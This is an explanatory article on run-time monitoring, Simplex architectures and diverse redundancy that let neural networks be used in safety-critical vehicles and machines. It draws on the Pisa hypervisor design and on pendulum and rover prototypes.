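# Run-time monitoring and diverse redundancy for deep learning in safety-critical systems

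## Why a neural network needs a protective system around it

Safety-critical systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, a train's brakes or an automated car's steering, can kill or injure people or do serious damage if they fail. Engineers have long written the software for these systems by hand, under standards that specify what evidence of safety to collect. Deep neural networks instead learn tasks from examples, and they do some tasks, especially interpreting camera images, better than any hand-written program. But nobody has yet found a way to show that a large network will never fail dangerously.

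Run-time monitoring and diverse redundancy let engineers use such a network without that proof. They treat the network as untrusted and build a system around it. Monitors check the network while it runs, differently built parts check one another, and a simpler controller takes over when something goes wrong. In aviation, this is called run-time assurance.

A road vehicle may use a neural network to list the obstacles in each camera picture with their positions, and a second program to brake for or steer around the listed obstacles. If the network misses a pedestrian, the vehicle will not react to that person, because the second program responds only to what is on the list.

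### What engineers ask of ordinary software

Civil aviation follows DO-178C, guidance for airborne software from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) summarises its main demands. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and back again (traceability), derive their tests from the requirements, and measure how much of the code those tests run. How much the tests must cover depends on how much harm a failure could do, rated from level A (most critical) to level E (no effect on safety). Level C software needs tests that run every statement. At level B the tests must also take every branch both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a branch can change the outcome on its own.

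If no requirements-based test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Engineers measure coverage partly to find the second case. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, summarizes the standard as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

Control software also has to meet deadlines. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that scheduling theory can guarantee every deadline if the total processor load stays below a threshold, but the calculation requires a worst-case computing time for each task.

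Carmakers face similar demands under ISO 26262, which requires them to show that the delivered car satisfies all its safety requirements. *Traceability and Deep Learning* (Borg, Englund and Durán, 2017) calls this a typical use of traceability. The standard's drafters assumed that software would be programmed, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, and a trained network does not fit that assumption.

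### How the camera network resists each demand

Suppose a vehicle is required to "report every pedestrian within 60 metres". In a hand-written program, engineers would break this requirement into smaller ones until each matched a few lines of code. The camera network's code does little more than multiply and add. Its response to pedestrians depends on its weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusted until the network gave the right answers on the example pictures. No engineer set any weight to meet the pedestrian requirement, so, as Cofer notes, nothing in the code can be traced to design intent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for the European aviation regulator EASA that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

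*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed tracing the requirement to the training pictures instead. A reviewer whose comments the paper reprints objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirement. The objection seems right, because pictures of pedestrians show what the engineers wanted the network to learn, but it may have learned something else from them.

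Code coverage is also a poor guide to how well a network has been tested. A typical network performs the same operations on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty road runs nearly every statement, and the tester learns almost nothing from it. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this helps, because a neuron has no clear meaning as a program variable does, and the resulting score may have no relation to the property under test. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification in the car industry, treated what counts as sufficient coverage of a network as an open question. Without a useful coverage measure, testers lose their main tool for finding unintended behaviour. In ordinary software, such behaviour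 has an identifiable location, such as a particular line. In a network, according to the conference abstract *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, it may emerge from the training data and appear only when a new input produces an activation pattern that never occurred in training.

Engineers can still estimate how often the network errs. Bensalem and colleagues write the quantity as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)]\; O_p(x)$$

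where $x$ runs over all possible pictures, $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ the correct one and $O_p(x)$ the probability that the vehicle meets picture $x$ in use. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so $G$ is the chance of a wrong answer on the next picture. The trouble lies in $O_p$. A test gives a fair estimate only if its pictures turn up as often as they would on the road, and the odd pictures on which a network is most likely to fail are also the ones that a test set is most likely to lack.

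Neural networks' error rates have been high by the standards of safety engineering. *Deep Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Casini, Biondi and Buttazzo) cites the winner of a 2017 image-recognition contest, which was 97.74 per cent accurate by the contest's measure. At that accuracy, a network processing ten pictures a second would make an error about every four seconds. Networks have improved since, but in 2023 Bensalem and colleagues still thought failures were so easy to find that a perfect model was unlikely in any real application.

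Mathematical proof works for small networks. Reluplex, an early proof tool, established ten properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They apply their own method to a simplified relative of that system, for which a table already lists the correct advice for every situation on a fixed grid. They run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong, at most 3 per cent in the best designs, in a smaller table that overrides the network. The combination is correct on the whole grid. The method depends on having a full table of correct answers, and no such table exists for all the pictures a camera might take.

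Response time is uncertain too. Casini and colleagues describe how TensorFlow, Google's software for running networks, spread its work over a processor by having idle threads take waiting operations from busy ones, which favours a short average time over a predictable one. A trained network's outputs can also change when it is moved to the vehicle's computer, partly because computers round numbers, so adding three of them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the effect of rounding, which makes it one of the more tractable difficulties.

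According to Christensen and colleagues, aviation developers have so far fitted learned software into the conventional process only up to level C, and only for select applications. An obstacle detector would normally have to meet a stricter standard if its failure to report an obstacle could kill someone.

### Four sources of failure

People usually think of a neural network failing on an unfamiliar input, as when a camera network trained on dry streets encounters snow. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, deliberately caused this problem by training an aircraft's taxiing network on morning pictures and running it at four in the afternoon. Ordinary-looking pictures can also cause errors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes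 these errors as hard to guard against because nobody knows beforehand what to look for.

A deliberate attack can look like an accidental failure from outside. Casini and colleagues note that changing a few pixels may change the network's output, and an attacker can search for those pixels. An attacker can also break into the large body of software that runs the network and work from there towards control of the steering.

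A neural network's output can be correct but arrive too late to be useful. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 10 metres in half a second, so a pedestrian reported half a second late may already be too close to avoid.

A hardware fault can cause an otherwise reliable network to give a wrong result, even on an easy image. The fault may flip a bit in a weight or an intermediate value once, or every time the program uses a damaged circuit. If the computer reports no error, engineers call this silent data corruption.

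Different faults need different remedies, even when they cause the same symptoms. Running the network twice on the same image can expose a transient bit flip, but if snow causes the network to miss a pedestrian, both runs will miss that pedestrian. More training on snow doesn't prevent bit flips, and neither remedy makes the network respond sooner.

### The parts of the protection

Isolation keeps a fault or an intruder in the neural network's software from reaching the most safety-critical software. Engineers usually isolate software with a hypervisor, a thin software layer that splits one computer into separate virtual machines. The neural network that processes camera images can then run in one virtual machine and the emergency braking software in another, on the same chip.

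Monitoring checks at run time whether the network may stay in charge. The component that makes this decision is the functional monitor.

Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs, so that the system keeps working when one fails. Diversity means making those parts different. If three computers run identical copies of a neural network that processes camera images, two will outvote a third that has a bit flip, but all three will make the same mistake when given the same misleading picture. Designers can build the parts differently (design diversity) or feed identical parts different versions of the input, such as pictures from two cameras (data diversity). Either way, the gain depends on how often the parts still fail together.

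Recovery begins when the system detects a problem. A safe controller, simpler than the network and built by established methods, takes over the vehicle. The system may also reload the network from a clean copy, which engineers call rejuvenation. Casini and colleagues outlined several of these parts, and a fuller layered design from Pisa followed in 2019.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the basic way to combine an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a monitor. It grew out of a problem in factories, which were afraid to upgrade their control software. In a 1995 report, Sha and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describe a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield. The plant never adopted it because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production, and the line manager didn't want that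 to happen again. The standard safeguard, several computers running the same program and voting, didn't help. If the engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones, even if the new program is better. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the plant fails.

In Simplex, the two redundant controllers must meet the same requirements but need not produce the same output, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. Sha and colleagues call this analytic redundancy. The new controller runs the plant while the trusted one stands by, and a monitor returns control to the trusted one before the plant reaches a damaging state. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could put arbitrary bugs into the control program, and according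 to the report, this never made the control worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the method to a standard process in chip manufacturing.

Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" turned the upgrade technique into a general principle. Sha argued that reliability depends less on how diverse the parts are than on a simple, reliable core for the critical functions. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program tries to sort the list first. A small verified component lets it rearrange items but not add or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list.

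Controllers need a different test, because often nobody can say whether a single command is correct. Sha's rule is to ask where the command would leave the system. If the resulting state is one from which the safe controller can still keep things stable, the command goes through; if not, the monitor rejects it. For the camera vehicle, let the safe controller be a full brake that slows the car by $a = 5$ metres per second squared. From speed $v = 20$ metres per second it needs

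$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the monitor decides ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between decisions, so the monitor may let the neural controller keep its speed only while at least 42 metres of road ahead are free.

For this to hold, according to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The assumptions can also fail. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage changes how a system responds, so the original design may no longer fit it. With worn brakes that deliver half the deceleration, the car needs 80 metres to stop.

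The camera case has another weakness, because the vehicle needs the network to find the free distance ahead, whereas a sensor can measure the pendulum's angle directly. Fenn and colleagues face the same circularity in a related design, where checking a perception system's output requires perception that is already trustworthy. A monitor for obstacle detection therefore needs either another source of information or some sign that the network is facing inputs it can't handle reliably.

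### Where a monitor can watch

Cofer lists four positions for a monitor:

| Position | What the monitor checks | On the camera vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | Whether the input lies where the network is known to perform poorly | The picture is too dark |
| Internal activations | Patterns inside the network linked to low confidence or surprise | The pattern resembles nothing from training |
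| Network output | Whether answers break fixed limits or contradict one another | An obstacle vanishes between two pictures |
| State of the physical system | Whether the vehicle itself is nearing a safety limit | The car drifts towards the edge of its lane |

Each type of monitor has a drawback. Fenn and colleagues observe that many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, which raises the problem of trust again. A monitor that checks only outputs needs a definition of a safe output, but an empty obstacle list is safe only when the road is empty, and the monitor can't tell that from the list. Monitoring the physical state avoids both problems, but by the time it reveals that the network missed a pedestrian, there may be little room left to brake.

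Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. This matters because current aviation practice allows a less trusted function at level C inside a level A system only if the monitor detects all of the function's failures under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues are not sure that anyone can achieve this for a neural network.

### Stopping and carrying on

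How capable the safe controller has to be depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely after a fault. A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state. A train, for example, can brake and stand still on the track, so its safe controller needs to do little more than apply the brakes. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working at an acceptable level after the fault, at least until it has landed.

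According to Sha, the Boeing 777's secondary flight controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which have more than 25 years of service. They are simpler than the 777's normal control laws, but they can fly the aircraft. A neural controller that does something no conventional program can do has no such predecessor to use as a backup.

The camera vehicle is somewhere in between. Casini and colleagues suggest stopping the car in an empty space when the network fails, but something other than the failed network must steer the car and detect obstacles during the few seconds it takes to get there.

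## The 2019 Pisa proposal and its unsolved problems

Casini and colleagues had sketched a car in which a conventional image-processing program monitors each neural network and redirects the car to a safe action when the network misbehaves. They left open what kind of program could do this. In 2019, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues at the same laboratory, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, described a fuller design in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*. It puts a Simplex architecture on top of a hypervisor, replaces the single neural controller with several different ones, and adds a simulation of the near future. The letter lists open problems and reports no experiments.

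### Who may touch which device

The hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and hosts two virtual machines, the rich domain and the critical domain. The rich domain runs the neural networks on a large operating system such as Linux. The critical domain runs the safety functions on a real-time operating system, which engineers build to meet deadlines. Each domain can reach only some of the devices:

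| Device | Rich domain | Critical domain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other high-performance sensors, fast data buses, network interfaces | Yes | No | Their drivers mostly exist only for large operating systems |
| Graphics processors and other accelerators | Yes | No | The same |
| Simple, older sensors | Yes | Yes | They connect through simple circuits that need little software |
| Actuators, such as brakes and steering | No | Yes | They act directly on the physical system |

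Biondi and colleagues assume that engineers will certify only the hypervisor and the critical domain. Certifying the rich domain as well would mean certifying Linux, the camera drivers and software such as TensorFlow, whose developers did not follow the coding standards for safety-critical software. Leaving the rich domain uncertified is plausible because the devices are divided between the domains. The rich domain may crash or an attacker may take it over, but it has no direct access to the brakes or the steering, and its commands reach them only through the critical domain. The whole system must stay fail-safe or fail-operational as long as the hypervisor and the critical domain are intact.

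The safe controller must therefore keep the vehicle safe without the camera, whatever its sensors report.

### One control cycle

Suppose the camera vehicle has three neural controllers and makes ten decisions a second. At the start of a cycle, the camera sends a picture to the rich domain, while simple sensors send both domains the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead. The three controllers receive the same inputs, and each proposes the same kind of command, perhaps a target speed. For design diversity, they use different networks or networks trained on different pictures. A controller can take its command straight from a network, or use the network only to recognise objects and leave the rest to ordinary code.

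The hypervisor carries the three proposals to the critical domain, where a voting step merges them into one command. Biondi and colleagues do not prescribe a voting rule. One possible rule is to take the middle value, so proposals of 20, 20 and 12 metres per second would give 20.

The functional monitor then compares this command with the readings from its own sensors. At 20 metres per second, the safe controller described earlier needs 42 metres of free road. If the distance sensor measures 41 metres, the monitor rejects the command and the brakes follow the safe controller. If it measures 60 metres, the brakes follow the merged command. In the first case, the outvoted controller may have been the only one to detect the obstacle, so the vote cannot replace the monitor.

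### What triggers the safe controller

A dangerous command is the most obvious reason to switch and the hardest to detect. The functional monitor also handles late commands, using a watchdog timer that triggers the switch if no command arrives by a set deadline. To choose a sensible deadline, engineers must know how long the networks may take. If it is too short, the car will brake for harmless delays, and if it is too long, the car will use up its stopping distance while the monitor waits.

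Two further monitors work at the hypervisor level. The security monitor looks for intrusions. It can, for example, enforce control-flow integrity by checking that a program jumps between instructions only along routes that its code allows. An attacker who takes over a program often has to make it leave those routes. A violation forces the switch regardless of the functional monitor's result. The health monitor looks for crashes in the rich domain and hands control to the critical domain when it finds one. It also tests the memory and the attached devices.

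Finally, the look-ahead simulator can trigger the switch when it predicts that the neural controllers are steering towards danger.

Biondi and colleagues want these detectors to be uncorrelated, with each using a different technique to find a different class of fault. Some faults will still trigger more than one detector. A crash in the rich domain stops the flow of commands, so the watchdog should detect it even if the health monitor does not. Most of the detectors will miss other faults. If someone alters a stop sign so that the networks misread it, the software still runs normally, violates no control-flow rule and answers on time. The functional monitor then has to catch the error, and it may not have a sensor that can read a sign.

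### Handing control back

The functional monitor must also decide when the neural controllers may resume. If it used the same 42-metre limit to suspend and resume them, and the measured distance wavered between 41.8 and 42.2 metres, the car would brake and release the brakes several times a second. Such rapid switching is unpleasant and can make a system unstable even if each controller works well alone.

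Biondi and colleagues therefore call for hysteresis, a stricter condition for regaining control than for keeping it. For example, the monitor might take control away below 42 metres and return it only above 50. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, mentions blending as an alternative, in which the system mixes the two controllers' commands during the handover.

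After an attack or a crash, the neural controllers need repair before they can resume. In the later design, the hypervisor can shut down the affected virtual machine and restore a trusted backup. The hypervisor monitors the virtual machine from outside, so malicious software inside cannot switch the monitoring off.

### The look-ahead simulator

The functional monitor may notice a danger so late that the safe controller can only stop the vehicle. Biondi and colleagues propose to gain time with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the physical system. The simulator starts from the present situation, lets the neural controllers drive the simulated vehicle for a while, and checks whether it gets into danger. Because other road users are unpredictable, it may have to simulate several possible futures.

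The simulator needs its own copy of the neural controllers and the voting step, because a controller may carry information from one picture to the next, such as an estimate of an obstacle's speed. If the simulator used the working copy, the controller's information about simulated obstacles would get mixed with its information about real ones.

An early warning may let the car keep driving, which the letter calls a fail-operational response, where a late one may allow only a fail-safe stop. With 42 metres left at 20 metres per second, the car must brake at its full 5 metres per second squared. If the simulator predicts the danger at 80 metres, half that braking is enough, and the safe controller may have time to slow down behind the obstacle or steer around it.

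The simulation requires a great deal of computing. Suppose the simulator looks two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second and tries five futures. With three neural controllers, each prediction takes $3 \times 20 \times 5 = 300$ controller runs, compared with three runs to drive the real car. Making a new prediction at every decision would multiply the load by a hundred. The simulator may also have to generate realistic camera pictures for the networks at each step. A computer large enough to do this would cost more and use more energy.

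The simulator may also be inaccurate, because engineers may have no good model of how the physical system behaves in a complicated environment. Biondi and colleagues suggest studying whether cruder models would be good enough, and judging a simulator by how often it raises false alarms and how much earlier than the functional monitor it detects a fault. They expect the simulator to suit systems with very powerful computers, or slower systems such as factory machinery, where there is more time to calculate. They call it optional because of the computation it needs and the lack of good models.

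Another reason not to depend on the simulator is that it needs the neural controllers and so runs in the rich domain, where an attacker or a crash can disable it. It also cannot warn of a pedestrian whom no sensor or network has detected, because the simulation will not include that pedestrian.

### What the authors left open

Biondi and colleagues think the functional monitor is probably the hardest part to design. One existing method follows Sha's rule and calculates in advance the recovery region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still take over. Another, reachability analysis, estimates every state the system could reach from its present one and checks whether any is dangerous. A third only reacts to detected faults. According to the letter, such methods either do not apply to complex systems or are so conservative that the neural controllers are rarely used.

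The position was largely the same seven years later. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026), the journal version of the group's later paper, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues recommend calculating the recovery region with Lyapunov methods, which use an energy-like quantity to prove that a system settles down. The calculated region always lies inside the true one, so any error is on the safe side, but the method requires both the physical system and its safe controller to be simple. Reachability analysis can need more memory and processing than a real-time system has, and it scales badly with the number of variables. When nobody can write equations that cover the dangerous situations, Nesti and colleagues instead use a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. They leave monitors of the network's own behaviour, including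 detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, to future work.

The other challenges in the 2019 letter concern the computer and the evidence:

- Engineers need an accurate simulator that runs fast enough for its warnings to be useful.
- The networks must answer within predictable times. Biondi and colleagues suggest field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, because they behave more regularly than graphics processors.
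- Someone has to choose and configure the security and health monitors and connect them to the switching logic.
- Restart-based recovery, which clears a fault by restarting the software, needs support in the architecture.
- The whole design needs demonstrations in real applications.

In a comparison table, Nesti and colleagues themselves rate the 2019 design as only partly handling faults in the neural networks and as lacking validation on a physical system. They have since tried a simpler version, without the look-ahead simulator, on a pendulum and a small rover.

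### Whether checking is easier than doing

Biondi and colleagues thought a good functional monitor was possible because the logic for detecting a faulty command "may be far simpler" than the logic for computing a correct one. A small neural network might then do the monitoring, and engineers could verify it mathematically or test it almost completely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises against using machine learning in such guards, because it may make the guards' behaviour unverifiable and because guards need more assurance than the sensors they guard. Proof tools have succeeded on small networks, which weakens this objection somewhat. But a proof also needs an exact statement of what the monitor should detect, and nobody has one for camera images.

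In some cases, such as Sha's sorting example, the premise is plainly true. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) helps to find other such cases by separating the question of whether a system's internal model of the world is accurate from the question of whether its actions are safe, given that model. The second question is often easy to check. If a car's model places an obstacle 41 metres ahead, simple arithmetic shows that the car must brake. Most of the difficulty is in finding the obstacle, which traditional safety monitors often assume has already been done, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out.

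If a monitor can recognise every hazard on the road, it seems to do the network's job already, and engineers could drop the network and use the monitor's perception instead. If the monitor cannot recognise every hazard, the car will sometimes meet one that both it and the network miss.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, reach a similar conclusion by listing three properties that a monitor for an automated car would need. It should be verifiable (simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor can have only two of these. The automatic emergency brakes in many cars use radar and fairly simple rules, but they may brake too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception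 system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it then depends on software that nobody can verify.

They use snow as an example of the problem. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect some of the pulses. If the monitor brakes whenever a few reflections come from nearby, it will stop the car for snow on an empty road. If it waits until 10 per cent of the reflections come from nearby, it may miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. To tell snow from a motorcycle, the monitor needs the kind of complicated software it was supposed to avoid.

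#### Safety and performance as different tasks

The best reply to the dilemma is that driving safely for the next few seconds takes less understanding than driving well. A car following a route through traffic has to recognise lanes, signs and other road users and anticipate what those users will do, but to avoid hitting a wall it only has to detect that something solid lies within its stopping distance. A monitor with a distance sensor can do that without identifying the object, but it couldn't replace the neural controller because it couldn't follow a route. Biondi and colleagues had this separation in mind when they suggested that a functional monitor could use the proposed commands and information from other sensors instead of the camera images.

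The reply works well for a slow warehouse robot. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, stops within half a metre. A simple sensor can cover that distance, and if the robot stops for a dangling plastic bag, it loses a few seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop. Its monitor has to detect obstacles at that range, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous.

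It also fails for hazards that a simple sensor cannot measure. A red traffic light doesn't block the road, and a child on the pavement may be outside the car's path until it is too late to stop. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, some perception tasks that are essential for safety can only be solved with machine learning. For those, a separate, simpler safety task may not exist.

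#### Letting the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose to keep the monitor simple by requiring the main controller, which may use any algorithm, to send a certificate with each command. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the command to be safe. In their snow example, the controller removes the reflections it attributes to snowflakes and sends the rest. The monitor checks that every remaining reflection comes from beyond the stopping distance, that together they cover the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. A laser pulse that came back from beyond the stopping distance must have had a clear path that far, so if the checks succeed, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. In the full design, the sensor signs its readings cryptographically so that a faulty or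 malicious controller cannot invent them.

The monitor does not need to recognise snow. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and removes its reflections, the evidence has a gap and the monitor rejects the command. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates for a clear road despite the confetti, and it rejected them when the experimenters made the controller filter out the cables.

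The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of the controller's lines, so the ratio is a poor measure of the difficulty of this particular task, although anyone verifying the controller would have to verify the libraries too. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand. They also used an automatic prover to confirm, for up to 100 readings, that passing the checks rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

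Checking a result can be much simpler than producing it, even in perception, if the controller can supply evidence that a simple program can check. Laser readings are unusually good evidence because each one physically shows that a line is clear. It is hard to think of a camera picture that would show as directly that nobody is about to step off the kerb. Even laser readings do not distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and a tall, thin pole can fit into a gap between readings. A bug that prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate will also stop the car, even on an open road.

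Cross-checking can also find errors without repeating the whole task. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) compares the results of different perception modules and calculates an upper limit on how many faulty modules the comparison can detect. This limit depends on how much redundancy the system has. Comparing two modules' distance estimates takes little code, but it cannot detect the error when both miss the same pedestrian.

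#### How much an imperfect monitor is worth

A monitor that misses some hazards can still prevent many accidents. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by the safety they add, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost when they intervene. Suppose a network would overlook 100 obstacles in a year of driving, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also brakes unnecessarily 500 times. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how dangerous the unnecessary stops are.

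In their 2019 proposal, Biondi and colleagues conclude that their design lets engineers leave the neural controllers out of certification altogether. This holds only if the certified parts catch the networks' dangerous errors on their own. The network would still have to handle the ten obstacles that the monitor missed.

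## A pendulum and a rover controlled under a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues described two prototypes in a September 2025 preprint and a 2026 journal article. One balances a pendulum and the other drives a small rover along a corridor. Like the 2019 proposal, both have a rich domain and a critical domain on one chip. The hypervisor, CLARE, is a product of the Italian company Accelerat, in which three of the authors declare a financial interest.

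### The pendulum and its two controllers

In a Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The pole can stay upright only if the motor keeps correcting the arm's position. Two sensors measure the angles of the arm and the pole, and the software works out how fast each angle is changing. These four numbers make up the pendulum's state.

The safe controller multiplies each number's deviation from its target by a fixed factor and adds the results to get a motor voltage. The factors come from a standard calculation in control engineering. Another conventional program swings the pole up from its hanging position at the start.

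The neural controller also turns the four numbers into a voltage. It is a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 adjustable parameters in total. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which tried 50 networks in each of 250 generations and bred the next generation from the better half. A network scored points for every moment it kept the pole within 20 degrees of vertical and the arm within 45 degrees of its starting point, and it lost points for using high voltages. The simulation gave the pole random pushes so that the networks would learn to withstand them.

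Balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge, and the safe controller can do it alone. They chose the pendulum because it moves fast enough to test whether the architecture reacts in time. The experiment does not show how much a neural controller improves on a conventional one.

The critical domain reads the sensors and sends the state to the rich domain, where the network calculates a voltage and sends it back. The rich domain has no direct access to the sensors or the motor, so an attacker who took it over could send a bad voltage but could not falsify the state that the monitor checks.

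### The region of attraction

The pendulum's monitor relies on a recovery region calculated in advance, which control engineers call the region of attraction:

$$\text{ROA} = \{x_0 : \lim_{t\to\infty} x(t) = 0 \text{ when } x(0) = x_0\}$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ with the safe controller in charge, and 0 stands for upright balance. No formula gives the exact region for a nonlinear system such as this one. Nesti and colleagues therefore approximate it from inside with the largest ellipsoid they can fit, which contains every state that satisfies

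$$x^T P x < 1$$

$P$ is a four-by-four matrix of fixed numbers that sets the ellipsoid's widths and tilt. The left-hand side is a single number, which they call the instability index. It is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, explain why an ellipsoid is a convenient shape. Close to balance, the pendulum under its safe controller behaves almost like a linear system, $\dot{x} = Ax$, and the index then changes at the rate

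$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^T P x = x^T (A^T P + P A)\, x$$

Engineers can choose $P$ so that this rate is negative everywhere except at balance. The index then keeps falling while the safe controller is running, so a state that starts inside the ellipsoid cannot leave it. The linear approximation gets worse further from balance, which limits the size of the ellipsoid.

The calculation depends on a model of the pendulum, and the real pendulum may differ from it, so Nesti and colleagues simulated recoveries from many points on the edge of the ellipsoid with the model's parameters changed by 5 per cent. The safe controller recovered every time. They take this as a sign that the true region is much larger than the ellipsoid, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. If a recovery had failed, they could have lowered the limit below 1.

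An ellipsoid may leave out many recoverable states, because the true region can have any shape. Jäger and colleagues leave out fewer for a wheeled robot by dividing its possible states into small cells. For each cell, they calculate whether the safe controller can bring the robot back from every state in it without leaving the permitted area. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the safe controller, even though the robot's state has only two variables. With ten divisions per variable, two variables would give 100 cells and the pendulum's four would give 10,000.

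### From a push to recovery

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the monitor uses the index. Suppose that only the pole matters, that it leans by $\theta$ degrees, and that its lean is growing by $\omega$ degrees per second. Let the index be

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\omega}{50}\right)^2 + \frac{\theta}{10}\cdot\frac{\omega}{50}$$

The last term makes the index higher when the pole is falling than when it is swinging back, a difference that a monitor using only the angle would miss. At a lean of 6 degrees, the index is 1.08 for a pole falling at 30 degrees per second and 0.36 for one swinging back at the same speed.

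Someone now pushes the pole:

| Moment | Lean | Change per second | Index | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 1° | 0° | 0.01 | Neural controller |
| Just after the push | 3° | +20° | 0.37 | Neural controller |
| The network responds badly | 6° | +30° | 1.08 | Safe controller takes over |
| The pole stops falling | 7° | 0° | 0.49 | Safe controller |
| The pole swings back | 5° | −20° | 0.21 | Safe controller |
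| The pole is almost upright | 2° | −5° | 0.03 | Neural controller resumes |

To provide hysteresis, the monitor returns control to the neural controller only when the index drops below 0.1. If the limit were 1 for switching in both directions, the neural controller would resume while the pole was still leaning by 7 degrees. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by experiment, and it is cautious because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance. A state with an index of 0.1 is about a third as far from balance as a state on the ellipsoid's edge in the same direction. In four dimensions, the states that allow the neural controller to resume fill 1 per cent of the ellipsoid's volume.

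The real pendulum went through the same sequence when Nesti and colleagues pushed it hard. The network drove it towards instability, even though its training had included pushes. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pole back near balance, and the network then resumed control.

The return threshold matters less in some designs. Jäger and colleagues simulated three settings between 0.8 and 1 and found no systematic effect on how well their robot kept to its path. Their monitor takes control away at the edge of the large region built from cells and gives it back inside a much smaller ellipsoid, so the two limits are far apart at every setting.

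### The prediction that the prototype leaves out

The monitor checks the pendulum's current state, but the network's command affects the next one. If the index is 0.95 and the network outputs the wrong voltage, the pole may have left both the ellipsoid and the true region of attraction by the next check, and the safe controller can then no longer stabilize it. Sha's rule would prevent this because it requires the monitor to predict the state each command leads to and test it before the command is applied.

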